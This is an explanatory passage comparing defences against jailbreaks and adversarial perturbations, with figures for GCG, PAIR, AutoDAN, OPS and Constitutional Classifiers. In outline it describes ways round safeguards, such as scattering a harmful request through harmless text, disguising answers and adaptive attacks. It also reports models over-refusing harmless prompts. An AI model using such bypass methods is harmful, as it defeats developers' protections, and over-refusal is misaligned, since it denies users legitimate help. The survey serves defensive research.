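Each method protects best against the kind of attack it trained on. On Llama-3-8B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5 to 7.5 per cent but left PAIR's at 70.0 per cent, slightly above the 67.5 per cent for the model without CAT. MixAT trains on both kinds of attack by perturbing the embeddings of requests that a language model has already rewritten persuasively.

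These figures are rough. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured PAIR's success rate at 40 per cent on R2D2 and 10 per cent on CAT, almost exactly the reverse of the results in the table. Both studies used 40 requests from the same benchmark. PAIR generates new prompts on every run, and differences in chat formatting may also have affected the results.

Over-refusal is the main drawback. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the user asked more politely, and it also complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. The model had apparently learned, in part, to refuse the blunt style of its training examples.

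Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the embedding attacks but gave the hardest examples more weight. In simplified form, their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss with

c · log( average of exp(Lᵢ / c) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and a smaller c puts more weight on high losses. With c = 1 and two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the result is 2.43 instead of 2, and the harder example gets 88 per cent of the weight in the update. On Mistral-7B, this cut the average attack success rate from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent when added to CAPO, a relative of CAT that needs no ordinary questions. One version trained on Llama-3 resisted every attack but answered only 65 per cent of 40 simple, harmless queries.

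That perfect score is also less impressive because Zhang and colleagues didn't test PAIR, the attack that had succeeded most often against CAT on the same Llama model. They tested bare requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

Fine-tuning is nevertheless among the most common defences that Xu and colleagues list in their survey. It adds almost nothing to running costs, though developers have to repeat it for each new model.

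### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger search won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does, for images and for small enough changes. To classify a picture, the defender makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, with p above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

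R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The proof works because changing the picture by δ only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and the old and new distributions overlap. In the worst case, the label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = R. The defender must estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

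With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. An attack that moves all 150,528 values of a picture by the usual budget of 16 steps has a length of about 24, roughly twenty times as much. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 1.16 moves each value by less than one step. The guarantee therefore says nothing about the attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where OPS fooled a smoothed classifier on 69.4 per cent of pictures. (The plain iterated attack reached 26.2 per cent, and much of that is probably ordinary error.)

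SmoothLLM, published in 2023, applies the idea to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee requires an assumption, namely that a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. If α is the probability that the random changes reach k, and there are N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

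Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t greater than N/2,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With α = 0.8 and 11 copies, this is 98.8 per cent.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can check the assumption for attacks that don't exist yet. The assumption is reasonable for many nonsensical suffixes but implausible for readable attacks, because language models can understand text with typing errors. The image guarantee doesn't need this assumption because it covers every change smaller than R.

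Another method from 2023, erase-and-check, gives a stronger guarantee for text. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. If the filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests without a suffix, the system will therefore catch at least 95 per cent of the same requests with a suffix of up to d tokens, whatever the suffix contains.

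This takes a lot of computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to remove 20 tokens from a prompt of 60. Each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewrites the request as a story or a persuasive appeal, removing tokens won't recover the original request for the filter to detect.

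### Cleaning pictures and rewriting prompts

A defender can also try to remove small changes rather than prove them harmless. DiffPure adds noise to a picture to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to restore a clean picture for the classifier. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove adversarial noise. Wang and colleagues tested all three defences against perturbations built on an undefended ResNet-50. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

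| Defence | Plain iterated attack | With momentum | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 13.3 | 44.3 | 88.9 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 | 98.1 |
| NRP | 42.3 | 58.5 | 81.6 | 92.5 |

HGD offers no visible protection against MEF, whose success rate is 86.7 per cent both against HGD and on average across the seven undefended classifiers. DiffPure roughly halves MEF's success rate but barely affects OPS. One likely reason is that OPS makes random changes during its search, so its perturbations already have to survive something like purification.

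The results for TIM, another attack in the benchmark, support this explanation. TIM smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, which produces coarser perturbations. It does slightly worse than the momentum attack on the undefended classifiers (31.1 against 34.3 per cent on average) but much better on DiffPure (32.3 against 13.3 per cent). Coarse changes are presumably harder to tell apart from the picture itself.

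The closest equivalent for text is to have a language model paraphrase the prompt before the target model receives it. Paraphrasing is unlikely to preserve a nonsensical suffix, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a readable attack. It also harms legitimate requests that depend on exact wording, such as questions about a piece of code.

### Filtering out nonsense

A defender can also block odd-looking text outright. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

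perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens. If a model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives each token of a suffix a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is 10,000.

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested a filter that blocks prompts with a perplexity above 175.6. In one example, adding a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request gives the whole prompt a perplexity of 447, so the filter blocks it. Adding the same suffix to a 40-token request gives a perplexity of 159, so the prompt passes. Checking short stretches of text separately would fix this weakness but would probably block more harmless prompts that contain code, names or unusual formatting. Even without this change, the filter wrongly blocked 12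 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 2 per cent for a trained safety classifier.

Attackers can also restrict their search to likely tokens, though this hampers the search. Jailbreaks written by a person or language model naturally have low perplexity. To catch them, a filter has to recognise what the text is for, and harmful and harmless prompts can look very similar. A request for a thriller scene may come from an attacker or a novelist, and an email asking an agent to forward a file may be genuine. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, detected only 71.6 per cent of AutoDAN's readable jailbreaks against one Llama-3 model when it saw the prompt alone.

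The attacks that are easiest to filter are also those that transfer worst to well-defended models. A perplexity filter therefore adds little protection to a model such as GPT-5, on which transferred suffixes almost never work. It also doesn't stop readable injections, which sometimes work on such models.

### Small models as a warning signal

A classifier that also sees the model's reply has more information, but waiting for the full reply takes time. Cai and colleagues therefore use transfer to detect jailbreaks. If a jailbreak written for a large model often works on a tiny one too, the tiny model's reply can reveal the attack before the large model starts.

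1. A small draft model, with about 125 to 135 million parameters, writes 20 replies to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2 checks each draft together with the prompt. Refusals by the draft model also count as a sign of a harmful prompt.
3. If the guard flags more than 15 per cent of the drafts, the system refuses the request. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the large model.

The transfer rate doesn't have to be high. If each draft independently had a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, at least four of the 20 would be unsafe 89 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 per cent, as it might be for a harmless prompt, this would happen less than once in 20,000 prompts.

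With the OPT-125M draft model, the system cut the share of missed attacks by 57 per cent for GCG and 7.74 per cent for AutoDAN, compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98 per cent. The system also missed 17 per cent fewer attacks on average than a guard that waits for the large model's full reply, but results varied widely and it was not better in every setting. Its clearest advantage over that guard is speed. It detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the guard took more than 334 seconds in the slowest case.

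The signal may not be transfer in the strict sense. Models this small have little or no refusal training, so they may write unsafe text in response to any harmful request, with or without a jailbreak. They would still be useful detectors in that case, but only for requests they understand. Cai and colleagues argue that different tokenisers make it hard to fool the large model and the draft model in different ways at once. This is reasonable for suffixes, but less convincing for a readable attack that takes more skill to interpret than a model of this size has.

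### Classifiers around a commercial model

Anthropic built a more elaborate system around its Claude models, aimed mainly at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version. Anthropic wrote rules defining harmful and allowed content, used language models to generate many examples from the rules, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it.

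Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this defence cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest with prizes for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two further weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Both methods make the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 49 and 32.3 per cent. The loss varies, though, so an attacker may find a version that reduces accuracy less.

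The new system judges the reply together with the question. To save computation, it starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model computes anyway. It averages the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. About 5.5 per cent of traffic scores high enough to go to a separate language-model classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This adds about 1 per cent to the computation.

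Combining the two detectors works well partly because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. Different weaknesses may be easier to build into detectors than into chatbots, because a detector has only one narrow task.

The table gives the published results for four versions, all from tests by paid attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

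| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
| Question and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the final version is more robust than the two-stage version is weaker still. The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent fall from the original system's 0.38 per cent, to about 0.05 per cent, but the rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073 per cent.

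The stronger evidence for the final version is that about 1,700 hours of attempts produced no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. The same contest had produced none for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

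Testing a defence with transferred attacks measures how well it holds up against attackers who have never seen it. The defence is weak if the attacks succeed, but they may fail only because they were unsuitable. An attacker who studies the defence can build better ones, called adaptive attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published language-model defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One of the 12, Circuit Breakers, had let through at most 1 per cent of transferred suffixes in *AnchorRep*'s comparison.

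Nasr and colleagues recall that simple variants of known attacks had regularly broken earlier image defences published at leading conferences. A weak test can make a defence look robust even when stronger attacks that aren't adapted to it would succeed. Against the purification defence DiffPure, the plain iterated attack has a success rate of 8.7 per cent, while OPS, which was not designed specifically for DiffPure, reaches 88.9 per cent.

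Transferred attacks are still worth including in a test because they can expose a defence that only hides the model's gradients. They exposed this flaw in a classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained on one-step attacks made against that same classifier.

Independent testers put some of this adaptive pressure on commercial chatbots. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found safeguards improving but bypassed them in every system it tested. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
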